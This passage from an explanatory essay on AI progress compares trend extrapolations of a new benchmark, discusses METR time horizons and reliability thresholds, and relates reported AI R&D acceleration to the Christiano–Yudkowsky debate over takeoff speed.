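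A measure this new has no established trend, and very different curves pass through its first and last points. A straight line rises by about 3 percentage points a month and reaches 100% in another 20 months. An exponential doubles every 3.2 months and passes 100%, which is impossible, in about four months. A third curve multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor each month and reaches about 95% after another 13 months.

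The last step looks abrupt because the score nearly doubled. If 21% was the best score in late September 2026, when Opus 5.5 was new, then Fable 5.2's 41.3% was about two months ahead of an exponential trend from the 2.5% starting point, or nearly eleven months ahead of a linear one. Even a perfect score would have been less than four years ahead of the linear trend, so the index could not have recorded a ten-year jump. The 41.3% is strong evidence that AI can now do much more paid work than it could a year earlier, but it is almost no evidence about whether the progress was smooth.

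### From test scores to effects on the world

Test scores can rise steadily while practical effects arrive slowly, because tests are tidier than most work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its timings are closer to how long a new hire would take than to how long someone who knows the project would. Models are weaker on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

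OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, its agents' success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Their 50% horizon on this work was therefore probably two or three hours by October, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds a larger gap at 80% success, estimating a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. He argues that the gap is growing, so the choice of measure may affect the estimated rate of progress as much as the estimated level.

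Usefulness can also depend on a threshold even when scores rise steadily. If b is set to 1 in METR's formula, purely for illustration, a model with a 27-hour horizon completes an eight-hour task 77% of the time. An employer who needs 99% must wait until the horizon reaches about 800 hours. That is nearly five doublings, or about a year and a half at the recent rate. The score climbs steadily throughout that time, but the model remains too unreliable for the employer to use. In 2021 Yudkowsky made the same point about self-driving cars, which he thought would be almost worthless economically if they handled only 99% of road situations. Christiano expected the general weakness of early systems to matter more than such gaps in coverage.

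Christiano predicts that world output will double over four years before it doubles in one, and Yudkowsky predicts that it will not. Neither prediction has been tested, because both men would have expected the ordinary growth seen so far. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano suggested conceding if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending.

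Smooth progress can also leave very little time between major advances. One participant in a later discussion imagined that training the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ calculations, and training one far beyond human ability takes 10³⁴. Developers who triple their computing power every year would go from the first to the second in about a year, without any break in the trend.

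Evidence about AI speeding up its own development bears more directly on the original dispute. Christiano said in 2021 that AI should get continuously better at making further AI progress without human help, and that he would be very surprised if it went from making that progress far more slowly than people to making it explosively fast in under a year. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2021 exchanges and now works at METR, judged that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

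Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

People who follow AI closely had not expected this speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team did not foresee a substantial one, and that Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He also says the acceleration is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025. But that scenario overestimated the length of tasks AI could complete, with AI finishing software tasks of several months by now.

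Christiano predicted intermediate stages like this one, a twofold speed-up with people still doing much of the research. It counts against any theory in which AI contributes almost nothing to its own development until the final step. Yudkowsky's reactor comparison allows for such a stage, since a reactor just below the critical point also multiplies the neutrons it receives. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about what happens once AI needs no human help with the research, and OpenAI says people are still central to that work.
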